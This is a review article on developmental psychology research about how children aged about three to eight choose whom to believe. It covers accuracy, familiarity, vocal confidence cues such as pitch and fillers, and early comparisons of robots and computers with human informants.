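# How voice, tone and physical form affect young children's trust in AI

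## How do young children decide whom to believe?

Children aged about three to eight now ask questions of voice assistants, social robots and AI toys. Voice assistants, such as Alexa, are speech-driven programs heard through a loudspeaker or phone. Social robots interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture, and AI toys use a language model to hold open-ended conversations. Researchers in developmental psychology and children's product design have tried to find out whether a machine's sound and shape affect how much a child believes it, apart from whether its answers are true.

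In this research, voice means everything a listener hears in speech besides the words, including the speaker's apparent age and sex, the accent, and whether the sound is human or synthetic. Prosody is the part of voice that a speaker varies from one sentence to the next, namely pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm. Embodiment is the physical form through which a machine speaks, such as a plain loudspeaker, a soft toy or a humanoid robot. To vary only the embodiment, an experimenter can play the same recording through a loudspeaker and through a stuffed bear.

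The methods for studying children's trust in AI come from research on human speakers. That research starts with testimony, which is what a person or machine tells a child that the child has not checked. The person or machine is called the informant. Most of what a child hears at school is testimony. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, give the example of a pupil who learns that a muscle as big as a fist pumps her blood. She cannot look inside her body and knows nothing else that would settle the matter, so she can either take the teacher's word or go without the knowledge.

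Young children show selective trust, meaning they believe some informants more than others because of what they know or notice about those informants. In *How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz (2020) reviewed 63 papers covering 6,525 participants, most of them between two and five years old. They concluded that the psychologist Jean Piaget was wrong to think that children stay credulous until fairly late in development.

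### The selective trust experiment

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) helped establish the standard test in three experiments with 119 preschoolers. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) uses a version of the test that is worth following closely.

A child watches short films of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in yellow. A man puts a brush between them and asks each woman what it is called. One says it is a brush, and the other says it is a plate. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child for the right name. The same woman then misnames three more everyday objects. Preschoolers know these words, so they can catch the mistakes unaided, and every child in this condition did.

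The experimenter then shows the child a photograph of an object no preschooler can name, such as the plastic flapper from a toilet tank, and poses the "ask" question, "Which of these two people would you like to ask?" The film continues, and one woman calls the object a fep while the other calls it a riff. The experimenter then poses the "endorse" question, "What do you think it's called?" The child's answer measures endorsement, the acceptance of an informant's claim. Most experimenters add an explicit judgment question about which speaker was good, or not very good, at answering.

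A toilet flapper could as easily be called a "fep" as a "riff", so a child who prefers one name must be relying on who said it. Pasquini and colleagues chose women of similar age and appearance and had them use the same wording. The woman in pink was accurate for half of the children and the woman in yellow for the other half, so a preference for one color could not be mistaken for a preference for accuracy. To study the effect of voice or physical form, an experimenter instead keeps the speakers' track records equal and varies how they sound or what form they take. *Living in a digital ecology* applies a version of the test to voice assistants and robots.

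If a four-year-old hears names for four new objects and sides with the accurate woman on three of them, her endorsement score is 3 out of 4, or .75. Children who guessed would average .5, the chance level. But a guesser would still score three or four out of four nearly a third of the time (5 cases in 16), so one child's score is weak evidence of whom she trusts. A group's average is more reliable. If 20 children all guessed on four objects each, their average would fall between about .39 and .61 nineteen times in twenty. Pasquini and colleagues analysed 20 three-year-olds, who averaged .67, and 20 four-year-olds, who averaged .88. Both groups favoured the woman who had been right, the older children much more strongly.

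The endorse question requires children to choose one of two names, so the score measures which speaker they prefer, not how firmly they believe either one. A score of .5 therefore does not mean that children doubted both women.

### How large a difference children need

Few people are always right or always wrong. Pasquini and colleagues therefore edited the films to make the women's accuracy more similar, in one experiment with 41 children and another with 57. The children endorsed the more accurate woman at the following rates.

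| Familiar objects named correctly by the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | .67, above chance | .88, above chance |
| 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 | .68, above chance | .80, above chance |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 (first experiment) | .50, at chance | .80, above chance |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 (second experiment) | .55, at chance | .69, above chance |
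| 3 of 4 against 1 of 4 | .51, at chance | .62, above chance |

Three-year-olds favoured the more accurate speaker only when she had made no mistakes. If she was right three times out of four, they treated her like a woman who was never right. Pasquini and colleagues proposed that children of this age start by trusting everybody and stop trusting a speaker after her first error. Some of the children said something similar. When the experimenter asked which woman was not very good at answering, they objected that neither was. Corriveau and colleagues (2009) found a matching pattern when one speaker in the pair was neutral. Three-year-olds preferred the neutral speaker to an inaccurate one but did not prefer an accurate speaker to the neutral one, as if they had expected accuracy anyway.

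Four-year-olds behaved as though they were counting, but only roughly. They may count errors, or they may weigh errors against correct answers; these experiments cannot show which. When one speaker was right about three of four objects and the other about only one, endorsement dropped to .62, and on the ask question the four-year-olds were at chance (.53). One mistake versus three in four answers is therefore about the smallest difference four-year-olds can detect. Informants who err once in twenty answers and once in ten would be far harder to tell apart, but this experiment did not test such a pair.

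Sobel and Finiasz found that, across studies, scores on the ask and explicit judgment questions rose with age, while scores on the endorse question stayed roughly flat between ages two and six. But in tests that gave children two rival names for the new object, children under four scored near chance on the endorse question and older children scored clearly above it. So the difference that Pasquini and colleagues saw between three- and four-year-olds appears mainly when a child must choose between speakers.

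Tracking who has been accurate does not seem to require much insight into other minds. In their first experiment, Pasquini and colleagues also gave the children a false belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone can believe something false. For example, a child who has seen that a crayon box holds candles must say what a friend who has not looked inside will expect to find. Success on this task did not predict selective trust once they allowed for age. The eighteen children who failed every question on it still favoured the accurate woman whenever she had made no mistakes. However, the task was hard, with four-year-olds performing only at chance, and Pasquini and colleagues left open whether selective trust depends on understanding false beliefs.

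### One speaker alone

Children rarely hear two adults give different names for the same thing within seconds of each other. Usually one person says something, and the child can accept or reject it. Experimenters reproduce this with a single-informant version of the test, in which one speaker builds up a good or bad record and then makes a claim that nobody contradicts.

*In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2014) tested whether 182 children aged three and four would believe a speaker with a record of mistakes. When she was alone, the children systematically accepted what she told them. When a neutral speaker also offered an answer, they preferred the neutral speaker's. When a neutral speaker was present and available but volunteered nothing, the children accepted the inaccurate speaker's answer rather than ask the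 neutral one.

The same child can look sceptical when choosing between two speakers and gullible when hearing only one. With two speakers, remembering who was wrong earlier is enough to tip the choice between two ready-made answers, and the child still has an answer after rejecting one. With one speaker, rejecting the claim leaves the child with no answer, and perhaps with the awkwardness of refusing the only adult in the conversation. A child can therefore know that a speaker is unreliable and still accept the claim for lack of an alternative.

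Sobel and Finiasz dispute how general this is. They accept Vanderbilt and colleagues' result, but in their larger collection of studies, even two- and three-year-olds scored above chance on the endorse question with a single informant, and did rather better than with two. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement. If the lone speaker has been accurate, a child who believes everything will give the appropriate answer every time, so a high average need not mean that children reject inaccurate informants. The condition with a lone inaccurate speaker is a better test of that. It is also closer to the situation of a child alone in a bedroom with a talking toy, where no second voice offers another answer.

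### A familiar teacher who gets things wrong

Past accuracy is evidence that a speaker is knowledgeable. Children also respond to social cues, such as familiarity or kindness, which make a speaker appealing but don't show that she knows the answer. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested past accuracy against familiarity. Sixty-one children aged three to five watched films of a teacher from their own preschool beside a teacher from another preschool. The teacher whom one group knew was a stranger to the other group.

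Before either teacher had made any mistakes, children in all three age groups preferred to ask and believe their own teacher rather than the unfamiliar one. The two teachers then named four everyday objects. Half of the children saw their own teacher name every object correctly and the unfamiliar teacher name every object incorrectly, and the other half saw the reverse. The children then saw new objects and heard new names.

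Three-year-olds trusted their own teacher almost as much after she had misnamed objects, such as calling a spoon a duck. They chose her names for new objects over a stranger's 57% of the time, compared with 66% before, and the drop was not statistically reliable. Four-year-olds chose a familiar teacher's names more often after she had been right (up from 63% to 93%). After she had been wrong, they no longer preferred hers (down from 68% to 52%), though the decline was not statistically reliable. Five-year-olds chose a familiar teacher's names 79% of the time at first but only 15% after she had been wrong four times, preferring the stranger's.

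Each group had only ten or eleven children, but the five-year-olds' result is too large to be explained by the small groups. When their own teacher had made the mistakes, three-year-olds correctly answered two thirds of the questions asked straight afterwards about who had been good at naming things. A few minutes later, after the new objects, they correctly answered about a quarter. Corriveau and Harris suspect that the children's memory had shifted back towards what they expected of their teacher. When the experimenter asked why a teacher had used the wrong names, children of every age were more likely to say "just pretending" if the teacher was their own.

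Many other social cues have some effect on whom children believe. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, pooled 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found medium-to-large effects both for knowledgeable informants and for informants with attractive social characteristics. According to Sobel and Finiasz's summary of that analysis, when knowledge and social characteristics conflicted, children endorsed the knowledgeable speaker more often but showed no overall preference about whom to ask. Jaffer and Ma (2015) showed in *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* that a speaker's body can affect children's trust even when it has no bearing on the question.

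Evidence of knowledge and social cues overlap. A native accent marks a speaker as a member of the child's own group, but it is also fairly good evidence that she knows the local words for things. How sure a speaker sounds also falls between the two. Children themselves link niceness with knowledge. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that they expect nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice. Yet when the same children can choose between someone good at naming toys and someone good at mending them, they go to the first for names and the second for repairs.

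Children can only judge a speaker's track record on subjects they already know. Bernard and colleagues tested how children choose between speakers without one by having two puppets explain made-up words to 115 children aged four to eleven. One puppet said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", and the other said that a dibleur is a bird. The children preferred to ask and believe the second puppet, though they had no way of knowing whether it was right, and they kept this preference for new objects. A separate group of 110 children heard the second puppet make plainly false statements about familiar things, such as "a bird is a shoe". These children preferred the other puppet, whose statements were true but uninformative. From about age four, children treat saying more as a sign of knowing more, although an ignorant speaker can also supply detail.

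### Outside the laboratory

*Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested children's trust in a higher-stakes situation, with 240 children aged three to six at a Chinese preschool. A researcher whom the child knew took the child to the playground, told the child to stay there, then made an excuse and left. An unfamiliar adult walked up, claimed to be a teacher, and mentioned the child's mother's name, the class number and the class teacher's surname. These details were right for half of the children and wrong for the other half. The stranger then invited the child to another part of the school to collect a gift.

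The Association for Psychological Science's *Stranger Danger* reports that 80 per cent of the younger children left with a female stranger when her details were right, and 73 per cent when they were wrong. Among the five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 77 and 44 per cent. The younger children had noticed something, since they hesitated longer before leaving with a woman who had the names wrong. About half of the children refused to go with a male stranger, whether his details were right or wrong.

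Children use a speaker's accuracy to decide whom to trust when the decision has real consequences, but they do so later and less reliably than laboratory results suggest. More than four in ten of the older children followed a woman who did not know their mother's name. The setting resembles the single-informant test, since one adult makes an offer and no other adult competes with her. Kang Lee, one of the researchers, later wrote that laboratory studies show at best how children perform in ideal conditions, and that children in the real world seem less sophisticated than those described in journals. In a similar test, Li and colleagues (2026) have since found that three- to five-year-olds who better understood other people's thoughts and intentions were harder to lure away, and that training in this understanding made three-year-olds less vulnerable.

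### Believing, learning, liking and obeying

Researchers use "trust" to describe many kinds of behaviour, and four in particular need to be distinguished. For example, a child who leaves with a stranger has obeyed her, but may not have believed her claim to be a teacher, because a gift might have been enough to persuade the child to go.

Believing means accepting a claim as true, and researchers usually measure it by endorsement. Learning means keeping the information and using it later, when the informant has gone. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested both in 42 five-year-olds. Two speakers each pointed to a different object and called it the "Mido". The children found out only afterwards that one of the speakers called a baby a car and an apple a house. Most used this information to choose between the earlier claims. When the experimenter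 asked which object was the Mido, 29 of the 42 chose the reliable speaker's object, and 16 of those 29 gave her reliability as their reason. When the experimenter then showed the objects on a sheet of paper with neither speaker in sight, 31 children chose the reliable speaker's object.

Children can also learn from a speaker without weighing the speaker's accuracy. *Young Children's Reliance on Information From Inaccurate Informants* (Kim, Paulus and Kalish, 2016) found that children extended a label to further objects as readily when it came from an inaccurate speaker as from an accurate one. Children may also remember a claim without accepting it. Sobel and Finiasz describe earlier work in which preschoolers could often recall which object an ignorant speaker had called a "blicket" but did not use the word for it themselves. An experiment that measures only recall could therefore mistake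 memory for belief.

Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, measure liking for an informant separately from trust in the informant's claims. This separation is useful because the connection between the two changes with age. In a study of 134 children, *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, seven-year-olds chose different sorts of people to learn from and to share with, as the task required, while five-year-olds were less willing to learn from an informant who was mean. Familiarity is also distinct from affection. Corriveau and Harris had teachers rate how close they were to each of the three- and four-year-olds in their study. Closeness did not predict whom the child believed, but nearly all the ratings were high, so the study could have missed a weak link.

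Obeying an informant means doing what they say or want, and a child can do this without believing them. Boseovski and Thurman, in *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, had a zookeeper and a motherly figure give opposite reports about an unknown animal. Younger children endorsed the zookeeper's report but acted on the motherly figure's. Ma and Ganea, in *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), let children watch an adult hide a toy and then had the adult name a different hiding place. Four- and five-year-olds searched where they had seen the toy hidden, but most three-year-olds searched where the adult said it was. Where the three-year-olds searched cannot show whether they had come to doubt what they saw or thought the adult wanted them to look there.

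## Do children believe a speaker who sounds sure?

Children of four and five tend to believe a speaker who seems sure. Even a child who knows nothing about a speaker's record can notice how she talks. A woman who says "it's a lanternfish" at once, in a firm voice, seems more likely to know than one who says "it's a… lanternfish?" and shrugs. Psychologists call these signs confidence cues, and they include wording ("I know" or "I guess"), voice, facial expression and gesture. In most experiments the actors show all the cues at once, so it is hard to tell how much the voice contributes.

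### What makes a voice sound sure

English speakers usually let their pitch fall at the end of a statement and often raise it at the end of a yes-or-no question, so a statement that ends on a rise sounds like a request for confirmation. Speakers who are sure also tend to answer quickly and without a break, while unsure speakers slow down and pause, sometimes filling the pause with "um" or "uh". Loudness can also signal confidence, though none of the experiments below varied loudness alone.

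A filler such as "uh" might make a child doubt a speaker and still help the child learn the word that follows. Speakers produce fillers while searching for a word or planning a sentence, and sometimes to keep their turn in a conversation. *That's thee, uuh blicket!* (White, Nilsen and colleagues, 2019) puts the rate of such interruptions at about six per 100 words when adults talk to each other, and lower when they talk to children. Adults who hear a filler before an answer judge the speaker less likely to know the answer, but they also attend more closely to what comes next and remember it better. Even two-year-olds who hear an "uh" look towards the object whose name is harder to recall.

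### Separating pitch, words and gesture

The most direct test of pitch is Moore, Harris and Patriquin's *Lexical and prosodic cues in the comprehension of relative certainty* (1993). The researchers hid an object in one of two boxes and had two puppets give children contrasting clues to where it was. In the first experiment, with 30 children at each age from three to six, either one puppet used a stronger verb than the other ("know", "think" or "guess"), or one puppet's pitch fell at the end of the sentence while the other's rose. Three-year-olds did not reliably use either the verbs or the pitch. Four-year-olds trusted falling pitch more than rising pitch. Five- and six-year-olds went by the verbs and ignored the pitch.

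In a second experiment, with 40 children at each age from three to five, the puppets differed in both verb and pitch. The stronger verb sometimes came with falling pitch and sometimes with rising pitch. Four-year-olds could now tell "know" from "think" but did not use pitch. Five-year-olds used both, and pitch strengthened or weakened the effect of the verb.

These results do not show a steady improvement with age, since four-year-olds used pitch in only one experiment and five-year-olds used it only in the other. Moore and colleagues concluded that children start to use words and prosody as signs of certainty at about the same age, but rely more on words at first.

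In *Intonation and gesture as bootstrapping devices in speaker uncertainty*, Hübscher, Esteve-Gibert and colleagues (2017) tested 102 Catalan-speaking children aged three to five. Some had to detect uncertainty from wording and gesture, and others from intonation and gesture. The children did better when they could see the speaker's gestures. "Bootstrapping" here means that intonation and gesture help children begin to understand uncertainty before they have mastered words such as "maybe".

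The two studies used different languages and different tasks, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. The Catalan children had to recognise that a speaker was unsure, whereas the children in Moore's study had to act on what a puppet told them. A child could hear doubt in a puppet's voice and still look in the box it named.

Body language can influence children without speech. Birch, Akmal and Frampton (2010), in *Two-year-olds are vigilant of others' non-verbal cues to credibility*, found that toddlers preferred to copy someone who stood upright and looked sure over someone who shrugged and tilted her head. When children can see the speaker in an experiment, posture and expression, rather than speech, might therefore account for the whole effect.

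### A single "uhhh"

White and colleagues isolated the filler from other signs of uncertainty. They recorded two women naming objects and spliced a single "uhhh" from each woman into all of her hesitant sentences. They then played the recordings over films of puppets, so that facial expressions could not signal uncertainty. One puppet named three familiar things fluently ("this is a spoon") and another named the same things with a filler ("this is a uhhh spoon"). Each puppet then pointed to a different unfamiliar object, and both used the same new word for it, such as "mido". The experimenter asked the child which object was the mido.

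On the first two rounds, 31 children aged three and four chose the fluent puppet's object 63% of the time. On the next two rounds, the same puppets came back in new pairs and the figure dropped to 42%, not reliably different from chance. White and colleagues suggest that the children switched to improve their chances of being right at least some of the time. They repeated the experiment with 31 four-year-olds and stopped after two rounds. These children chose the fluent puppet about 72% of the time. When the experimenter asked if anything was funny about the way the puppets talked, some children mentioned the "uhhh". Those children had favoured the fluent puppet most strongly, and three of them said that the hesitant puppet didn't know as much.

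In the repeat, however, the experimenter gave the children more help by telling them beforehand, "One of these girls knows a lot and the other one doesn't." The filler was the main difference between the puppets, so this came close to telling the children to use it. The fillers were also long, at 1.3 and 1.5 seconds. When the experimenter in the next part of the study hesitated in person, her fillers averaged 0.8 seconds, which White and colleagues describe as consistent with natural speech.

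In the next part, which measured learning, an experimenter taught four new words to 62 children aged three and four while playing a sorting game with them. She first named each object once without hesitating. During the game she used each word twice more, saying two of the words fluently and two after a filler ("Look at thee, uh blicket"). Afterwards the children saw pairs of objects on a screen while a recorded voice named one of them, and the researchers measured how far their gaze shifted towards it. The children had learned the words equally well whether or not she had hesitated.

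The same hesitation that lowered endorsement when there were two speakers made no difference when children learned from only one. As in the single-informant tests of the previous section, nobody offered a competing name. The children had also heard the experimenter name every object fluently at the start, so they had good reason to think she knew the words.

A lone speaker's hesitation can make children less likely to believe her if they have evidence against what she says. Juteau (2025), in *How Do Children (and Adults) Interpret Confidence Cues?*, describes an experiment by Jaswal and Malone (2007) in which an adult showed three-year-olds an object that looked mostly like a key but had some features of a spoon. When she said flatly, "This is a spoon," the children believed her and inferred that one could eat cereal with it. When she said "I think" and looked uncertain, they went by the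 object's appearance instead. She varied her wording and facial expression together, so the experiment does not show that tone of voice can reduce belief.

### Sure but wrong, or sure but unkind

Confidence is a speaker's own estimate of what she knows, which may be wrong. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested how 96 four- and five-year-olds weighed a speaker's confidence against her past accuracy. The children watched films of two women. The confident woman said "Oh, I know!" in a declarative tone, looked satisfied and raised a finger. The hesitant woman said "I guess" with a rising pitch at the end, looked puzzled and shrugged. The two women therefore differed in wording, voice, facial expression and gesture all at once.

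Half of the children heard a confident woman and a hesitant woman give conflicting facts about unfamiliar animals, such as a lanternfish and a pygmy sloth, and knew nothing else about the women. These children sided with the confident woman 59% of the time. The other half first heard the two women talk about familiar animals. The confident woman was always wrong, saying for example that whales live in the ground, and the hesitant woman was always right. These children sided with the confident woman on only 40.5% of the questions about unfamiliar animals. Both figures differ from chance, but not by much.

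Among children who had heard the mistakes, those aged up to five years and one month chose the confident woman's answers 49% of the time, while older children chose them 32% of the time. Forgetting does not explain this difference, because the younger children were not clearly worse at remembering who had been right. They may not yet have known that past accuracy is a better guide than confidence, or they may have known it but been unable to disregard a woman who looked and sounded so sure.

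The experimenters had prepared two sets of answers, and the children happened to like one set better whoever gave it. In the analysis, this preference had a larger effect on their choices than whether the confident woman had been wrong before, which gives some idea of how weak the effect of confidence was.

Children also judge who is knowledgeable by accuracy. Fobert (2024), in *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, put accuracy and confidence in conflict for 87 children aged three to eight, who credited knowledge to the accurate speaker rather than the confident one. The study did not try to separate voice from other signs of confidence.

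*Do children go for the nice guys?* (Bergstra, de Mulder and Coopmans, 2018) tested whether four- to six-year-olds prefer to learn new words from speakers who are certain or uncertain, and nice or nasty. The children preferred certain speakers but showed no significant preference for nice ones. When the two qualities conflicted, they followed the certain speaker even if she was nasty. They preferred the nice speaker only when both speakers were certain. They still remembered the words a week later. The study didn't compare different ways of showing certainty, so it doesn't establish what role the voice plays.

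### A passing state or a lasting trait

A child who hears a confident answer could conclude that the speaker knows this particular thing, or that she is knowledgeable in general. A child who drew the general conclusion would keep trusting a speaker after one confident answer and keep doubting another after a single "um". Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, ran three experiments to find out which conclusion children draw. Their actresses used the same mixture of wording, tone, facial expression and gesture as Nena and Joyce.

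In the first experiment, 51 four- and five-year-olds watched one woman name five familiar objects confidently and another name them hesitantly. The children could not see the women's pictures, so they could not tell who was right. The women then gave different names for each new object. With some children, each woman kept her earlier manner, and with others the two women swapped. The children chose the name given by whoever was confident at that moment 75% of the time when the women had kept their manner and 71% of the time when they had swapped. In the swapped group, 81% of the children agreed with the newly confident woman about the first new object.

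The third experiment, with 41 children of the same age, removed the confidence cues from the test. After the same introduction, the experimenter said that the women had written down their answers, and read them out in a neutral voice. The children now chose the previously confident woman's names 50% of the time. They were no more likely to say that she knew a lot about bugs or stars, though 28 of the 41 could remember which woman had been sure. More of them wanted to play with her (25 of 37), but this was one of six questions, and Juteau and colleagues warn that the result may be due to chance.

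The researchers concluded that four- and five-year-olds treat a speaker's confidence mainly as a passing state. A teacher who admits she is unsure of one answer need not worry that the class will distrust her next one. But with only 41 children, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 58%, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

Older children may begin to generalise from a speaker's confidence. Fobert tested 84 children and found that school-age children, but not preschoolers, expected a confident speaker to be knowledgeable. According to Juteau's account of this study, six- to eight-year-olds who had heard a speaker confidently name objects expected her to know other words, but not other kinds of fact.

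Confidence had almost no effect on younger children. In their second experiment, Juteau and colleagues gave the naming task to 67 two- and three-year-olds, who sided with the confident woman 55% of the time, no better than chance. On the first object 69% did so, but after that many repeated whichever name they had heard last. The researchers also showed 72 children of this age a man playing with toys while nodding and exclaiming "aha!", or shrugging and murmuring "hmmm". The children copied him about as often whether he seemed sure or unsure. This conflicts with the earlier findings on toddlers and posture. Juteau and colleagues suspect that their tasks were too demanding, and the children always did the copying task second, when they may have been tired.

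### Whether the confidence is justified

Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often she is right. A well-calibrated speaker sounds sure when she knows and hesitates when she doesn't. To judge a speaker by her calibration, a child has to notice how sure the speaker sounded, find out whether she was right or in a position to know, and remember whether the two matched.

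An early study suggested that five- and six-year-olds cannot judge a speaker by whether her confidence matches her accuracy. Tenney and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, confidence, and calibration*, told children and adults a story in which two witnesses blamed different boys for hitting a ball through a window. One witness said she knew that the day was sunny, that the ball was red and who had hit it. The other was just as sure about the weather and the culprit but said "I think maybe" about the colour of the ball. The participants then learned that the day had been sunny but the ball was white. Adults switched to the witness who had hesitated over the detail she got wrong. Children stayed with the one who had been sure of everything, and so did adults who had to do another mental task at the same time. The witnesses differed in their wording, so the result does not depend on tone of voice.

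Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, made the task easier by letting children see at the time whether a speaker had any basis for her confidence, instead of revealing the facts later. In their first experiment, a man asked two women what picture was inside each of four boxes. One woman always answered confidently and the other hesitantly, in words, voice, face and gesture together. For about half of the 502 children, aged three to twelve, both women had looked inside the boxes. For the rest, neither had looked, and the researcher revealed that both were wrong. Afterwards both women named unfamiliar animals with equal confidence, and the children chose whom to believe and whom to ask.

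Three- and four-year-olds sided with the previously confident woman about half of the time, whether she had looked in the boxes (53%) or not (51%). Five- and six-year-olds sided with her 57% of the time if she had looked and 48% if she had not, and older children did so 55% and 51% of the time. From about age five, children gave her less credit if she had not looked, but they did not prefer the woman who had rightly hesitated. The same happened when the researcher asked which woman was smarter. About 72% chose the confident one if both had looked and about 54% if neither had, though when neither had looked, children favoured the hesitant woman more the older they were.

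The results from the children who saw both women look in the boxes also test the claim that confidence is a passing state. Both women now sounded sure, yet these children slightly favoured the one who had sounded sure before. Juteau and colleagues could not rule out an effect of that size. But the preference may reflect more than her earlier confidence. The other woman had looked at a picture of a rabbit and could only guess what it was, which is itself a reason to doubt her.

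Two further experiments tested confidence and hesitation separately. In one, with 84 children aged four to eight, both women answered confidently but only one had looked in the boxes. The children later preferred the woman who had looked as a source of new names 58% of the time, and 73% called her smarter. Even the four-year-olds did better than chance. In the other, with 76 children aged five to eight, both women hesitated and only one had looked. The woman who had not looked was right to be unsure, but the children did not favor her for it. Their scores on the two learning measures were at chance (.47 and .48), and seven- and eight-year-olds did no better than five- and six-year-olds.

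Birch and colleagues tentatively propose that children go through three stages. At first they trust confident people and ignore hesitant ones. From about four or five, they become wary of people whose confidence has no basis, but they still avoid hesitant people. They learn only after eight that a hesitant person may be a good source. The evidence for the last stage is a null result, and the children may have had a sensible reason for it, since a woman who looks in a box and still hesitates might have seen something unclear.

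Other studies fit the idea that children are slow to value an honest "I don't know". Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2016), in *The better part of not knowing*, told children how two people had answered questions such as how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world. One person gave an exact figure in the hundreds of trillions, and the other said that nobody could answer precisely. Children picked the second person as the better expert only from about age nine, although younger ones realised that the number would be hard to find out. The two people differed in what they said, not in how they sounded. Juteau's thesis reports that hesitancy affected both seven- to ten-year-olds' and adults' judgments of a speaker more than confidence did, so sounding unsure may hurt a speaker more than sounding sure helps.

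### Tone of voice against words and situation

Research on emotion gives another reason for caution about how much young children take from a voice. In *Inferring Emotions from Speech Prosody*, Aguert, Laval and colleagues (2013) tested five-, nine- and thirteen-year-olds and adults, with 20 in each group. Participants heard a cartoon rabbit called Pilou speak to a duck in scrambled syllables, which the experimenter said was a language only animals knew. Pilou sounded happy or sad in a dull setting, such as sitting on a chair or going upstairs. Participants then touched a picture of him smiling or crying to show how he felt.

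Tone of voice was the only clue to the answer. Five-year-olds were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Nine-year-olds scored 79%, thirteen-year-olds 81% and adults 97%. When the experimenter asked how they knew, some children cited the dull setting, saying, for instance, that Pilou liked sitting on chairs.

Five-year-olds can pick up some emotion from tone. When a separate group of 22 heard the same utterances without any story, they were right about 64% of the time. Adding a setting, even one that gave no information about Pilou's feelings, seems to have drawn children's attention away from his voice. When the words or setting do suggest an emotion, children usually rely on those instead of the voice. If someone says "It's Christmas time" in a sad voice, a six-year-old will think the speaker is happy, whereas an adult will think the speaker is sad. Aguert and colleagues review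 several studies in which children went by the words until they were nine or ten. In one of these, by Waxer and Morton, six-year-olds could attend to pitch when no emotion was involved, correctly touching a downward arrow when they heard the word "high" in a low voice.

Certainty and happiness are different, so a child who misses sadness in a voice might still notice doubt. Yet Moore's four-year-olds responded to certainty much as children respond to emotion. They used pitch when the words were the same and ignored it when the words differed.

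### How much is due to prosody?

A voice assistant can't shrug, so it matters which confidence cues children respond to. The experiments compared below tested a more confident speaker against a less confident one, and children had no information about how accurate either had been.

| Experiment | Age | What differed between the speakers | Choices favouring the surer speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, first experiment | 4 | Final pitch | Above chance |
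| Moore and colleagues, first experiment | 5–6 | Final pitch | No reliable effect |
| White and colleagues, first version | 3–4 | Filler | 63%, then 42% |
| White and colleagues, second version | 4 | Filler | About 72% |
| Brosseau-Liard and colleagues | 4–5 | Wording, voice, face and gesture | 59% |
| Juteau and colleagues, first experiment | 4–5 | Wording, voice, face and gesture | 73% |
| Juteau and colleagues, second experiment | 2–3 | Wording, voice, face and gesture | 55%, at chance |

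The experiments that combined prosody with other cues don't show that prosody caused any of the effect. Children respond to "I know" and "I guess" when the voice is the same, and to posture when nobody speaks, so they might have responded similarly if the actresses had spoken in a monotone.

The case for prosody therefore depends on the puppet experiments. White's fillers influenced children's choices about as much as the full performance did in the other studies, but the pauses were exaggerated and, in the stronger result, the experimenter gave a strong hint. Fillers are also only partly prosodic. They change the timing of a sentence, but "uh" is also a recognisable sound that some four-year-olds could name and explain. Falling pitch, which is purely prosodic, influenced four-year-olds in one experiment but not in the next.

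On this evidence, the sound of a voice can affect which of two speakers a four-year-old believes, mostly by making one of them seem unsure. It is unclear whether a firm, falling tone makes a child more likely to believe a lone speaker, because none of these experiments varied a lone speaker's tone while keeping her words and face the same.

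## Do children judge a machine by its track record, as they judge a person?

Children consider a machine's past accuracy when deciding whether to trust it. Danovitch and Alzahabi (2013) showed three- to five-year-olds two computers, one that had been right about familiar things and one that had been wrong. The children then relied on the computer that had been right for information about unfamiliar things. The computers presented only images, so neither a voice nor a humanlike body can explain the choice.

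Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019), in *What? That's Not a Chair!*, ran a similar test with two live robots and children of the same age. Both robots were Naos, 58 cm plastic humanoids that can speak and gesture, which were also used in most of the robot experiments below. The two looked and sounded alike, but one named familiar objects correctly and the other made mistakes, such as calling a car a book. Then the robots gave the same new word, such as "ferber", to different objects, and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. In a harder round, both robots called their objects a "gilly" and the experimenter asked for a "cheena". A child who believed the accurate robot about the gilly should hand over the other robot's object. Finally, the robots gave instructions for tidying up, and the child had to decide which to follow.

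The children favoured the accurate robot in some of these tasks but not all, possibly because the tasks test different things. The cheena round requires a step of reasoning as well as trust, and the tidying task measures obedience.

Experiments like these compare one machine with another. To find out whether children hold machines to the same standard as people, researchers have to compare a machine with a person.

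### A robot that has been wrong

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. They collected the data in 2017 and 2018, when probably few of the children had met a robot. Each child had one informant, either a Nao robot with a robotic voice or a woman who matched her movements to the robot's. The informant named familiar things, such as a ball and a book, accurately or inaccurately. It or she then named unfamiliar objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the new names.

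Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. Children younger than about four years and seven months accepted more from the inaccurate woman than from the inaccurate robot, while older children distrusted the two about equally.

The younger children's leniency towards the woman fits Vanderbilt and colleagues' results with lone human speakers. Li and Yow's younger children were less lenient towards the robot. One possible reason is that rejecting a person's answer may feel rude, while rejecting a robot's does not. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, an experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so that the child would not feel pressed to agree with the informant. This may be why the older children could reject a lone human's answers.

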